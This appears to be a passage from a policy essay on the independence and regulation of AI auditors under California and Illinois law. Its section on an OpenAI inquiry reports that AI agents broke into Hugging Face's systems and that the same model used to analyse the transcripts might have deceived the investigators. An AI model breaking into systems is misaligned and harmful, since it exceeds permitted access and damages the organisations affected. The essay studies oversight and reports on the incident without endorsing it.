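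Accountants must register like everyone else, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate and report back. The arrangement spares accountants from having to follow two overlapping sets of rules. But the agency may later adopt stricter independence standards, which, as the law is written, would apparently bind every registered auditor except accountants.

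### How the bill changed

The bill lost several of its stricter provisions on the way to the governor:

| | Earlier version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Taking a job with the client after the audit | Banned for 12 months | Allowed once the audit is over |
| Auditing a recent employer | Banned for 12 months | Banned for 12 months, but only for individuals who worked on the matter under audit |
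| Procedures filed with the state | Detailed enough for an outsider to judge them against industry standards | Names of the standards applied, and the basis for any claims of accuracy |
| Following industry standards | Required | Required "to the extent appropriate standards are available" |
| Knowingly misleading reports | Explicitly banned | No explicit ban |

The 12-month employment bar is probably the most serious loss. The enacted law bans job talks during the audit, but an auditor could still write a lenient report in the hope of an offer, then open talks with the client and start work there within days of finishing. Legislators had at first been tightening these rules, adding a ban on auditing a recent employer to a draft that covered only later jobs.

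The missing ban on misleading reports matters less, because laws against fraud still apply and the auditor has to sign the report.

Other changes made the bill stronger. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in July 2025 covered only audits required by state statute. Few statutes required them, so the register might have stayed nearly empty. The enacted definition also covers audits that companies commission voluntarily. Late amendments also added bans on auditing one's own work and on advertising without a registration number.

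### Which laws require an audit

Neither AB 1405, which regulates auditors, nor its companion, SB 813, which the governor signed on the same day, requires anyone to hire an auditor. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from the client's control. Clients may pay them at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

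SB 813 creates something like a quality mark, while AB 1405 sets a minimum for everyone. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the bill's framework as voluntary. One reason for a company to take part is that if someone sues over harm caused by its AI, the court can consider the company's audit under a recognised standard, though the audit does not decide the case.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the comparable laws in California and New York have no such requirement.

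The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls. Because the developer writes the framework, the auditor will partly be checking the company against its own promises, as in the European audits. The act limits the audit to one section, which does not include the duty to report serious incidents to the state, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the act's obligations in general.

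The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets, for example, or details that would endanger cybersecurity. The state also receives a redacted copy, and the act doesn't clearly entitle it to the full one.

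A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, the first penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue, whereas the European Union can fine platforms up to 6 per cent of theirs.

Illinois is now among the few places that require audits of this kind, along with New York City and the European Union. The developer hires the auditor, so this is a second-party audit by the definitions used here, although the Illinois act calls the auditor a "third party".

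### The case for accountancy's model

The first analysis of AB 1405 presented audits as a way to build trust in AI. It was written by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Bauer-Kahan chaired. Supporters often compared AI audits with financial audits. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, told legislators that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to the meeting-summary website Citizen Portal.

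British law did not require most companies to have an audit between 1856 and 1900, yet businesses kept working, and many had audits anyway because their investors wanted them. This precedent fits AI poorly because investors can refuse to put money into a company with unaudited accounts, but a welfare claimant can't refuse to be scored by unaudited software. Where the people who rely on an audit have no bargaining power, audits will happen only if the law requires them or somebody else pays.

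The argument works better for the most advanced AI, which Brundage and colleagues discuss. Its customers include governments, large companies and insurers, which need to know whether a developer's safety claims are true and could insist on an audit. The developer can't publish everything, because some details would help thieves or attackers, and few outsiders could interpret them. Letting companies check themselves has gone badly in other industries. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by examining confidential records and publishing only their conclusions, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same.

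They also want the auditor to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. A test of the finished product would miss harm that a model does before release.

Their plan for the profession is much more ambitious than California's. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. Auditors would earn graded accreditation, which a supervising body could revoke. AB 1405 allows auditors to be removed from the register and requires a waiting period in only one direction. Three of the paper's authors have an interest in the plan because they work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but most of the proposed safeguards would make things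 harder for auditors.

An opinion on last year's accounts stays valid, but a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the accounting model fits AI badly in this respect, and propose that audit findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. They also propose continuous automated monitoring between full audits, whereas Illinois requires only the yearly audit.

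### No settled standards

According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's work. The Chamber warned that a register without standards would encourage poor audits and create distrust.

The Chamber was right about the lack of standards. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini listed 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work, and surveyed 152 people from the field. They found that auditors had no widely used standards, so outsiders could hardly verify a company's claim that its product had been audited. They recommended compulsory audits against clear standards, with the key findings published, but were more tentative about accrediting auditors. New York's published audits suggest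 that the problem remains.

California still had reasons not to wait for standards. Accountants audited companies for most of a century before they agreed on theirs, and a register at least shows the state who is selling audits and what methods they say they use. SB 813 also requires working groups to help identify standards, and its criteria are due a year before the register opens. A better objection is that the working groups can settle some questions much more easily than others. They could agree on how to test whether a developer controls access to its models, but they are unlikely to agree on whether a risk score should have equal error rates or equal calibration across groups, because the dispute over that choice in COMPAS was about values.

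### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A good standard is of limited use if the client can pick the most lenient auditor. Khoa Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their accountancy-based *Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* inherits this weakness, since the auditee usually chooses and pays the auditor.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji, Peggy Xu and colleagues, examines how other fields handle such problems. It found that audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health differ widely in design, so "copying auditing" could mean many things. The best evidence on payment comes from the Gujarat pollution experiment described earlier, in which auditors became stricter once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

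Credit ratings provide similar evidence. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the organisations that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compared Standard & Poor's ratings with those of Moody's, which already charged issuers. Before the change, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

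In both California and Illinois, the client chooses and pays its auditor. SB 813 and the Illinois act forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, which stops the crudest kind of pressure, but a client can still replace a strict auditor the following year. The pressure could be severe in Illinois because so few companies meet the thresholds. An audit firm that earned all its income equally from four such companies would lose a quarter of it if it upset one and that client left.

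Illinois could fix this fairly easily by assigning auditors itself and paying them through a levy on large developers, similar to the one the act already imposes to cover the cost of administering it. An official might also choose badly or favour a firm with political connections, which is a reason to assign auditors at random from a list of qualified ones.

Audits are rare where no client pays for them. A 2026 study found fewer than twenty published audits by outside bodies across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and attributed the low number to a lack of funding. A register would not help people in those regions, who need funding for auditors independent of the companies they audit.

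Raji, Xu and colleagues conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable. Lawmakers also have to decide what auditors can see and who must act on the findings. AB 1405 specifies neither. Illinois law specifies what auditors can see quite well, but only partly settles who must act. This is because the state's Attorney General can sue a developer for violating the developer's own framework, but has to rely on a redacted report to learn of the violation.

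### The inquiry at OpenAI

An inquiry in the summer of 2026 showed that an auditor can lack independence even when nobody pays a fee. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that July, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms they worked under in detail.

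OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the investigation independent, and in some ways it was. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for the analysis. OpenAI first planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and praised the company's openness.

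But OpenAI had a large say in what the researchers could examine. It had asked for one of the seven agreed questions, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour, and it set the dates. The researchers could not assess the things an auditor of internal controls would have started with: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

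OpenAI could redact the report, so the researchers stated on the first page that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a sensible safeguard, and the Illinois act has a comparable one, which requires a developer to describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows.

The researchers relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for three people to read. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that its analysis was deceptive, but they could not rule that out. A financial auditor would be in a similar position if only a colleague of the suspects could read the ledger.

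The researchers disclose in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, which few auditors of any kind do. But removing the fee is not enough to make an auditor independent if the client controls access.

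A listed company can replace an auditor it dislikes, but it must still have one. OpenAI had no duty to give any outsider access. From 2028, Illinois will require such access for a yearly audit but not for inquiries into incidents. California's register would probably not have helped either, because the researchers studied the agents' behavior rather than whether OpenAI's controls complied with state law.

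### What is missing from the new profession

The main differences between the professions are these:

| | Auditor of a US listed company | Registered AI auditor in California | Auditor under the Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Accountancy licence, in a firm registered with the PCAOB | Registration, with no exam | "Demonstrated competence", with no register |
| Choice and payment | By the client, through a committee of outside directors | By the client | By the client, but not by result |
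| Joining the client afterwards | One-year wait before becoming finance chief | Allowed once the audit is over | No rule |
| Supervision | PCAOB inspects a selection of audits | Agency may investigate complaints | No provision for checking the auditor |
| Lawsuits by relying parties | Possible in some cases | No new right to sue | No new right to sue |

Some of these gaps will be hard to close. An investor who relied on false accounts can show a loss in dollars, but courts still restrict such claims for fear of unlimited liability. An applicant rejected by a badly audited hiring system would struggle to prove that a better audit would have got them hired. If everyone a system had scored could sue its auditor, few firms would take on the work, at least until they could buy insurance against such lawsuits.

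Supervision would be easier to add, and it seems the most urgent. Even accounting firms, with licences, detailed standards and decades of practice, fell short in nearly a quarter of the audits PCAOB inspectors examined in 2025. The rate among AI auditors may well be higher. Under current law, California will be unable to measure it, because its agency will investigate only audits that draw complaints.
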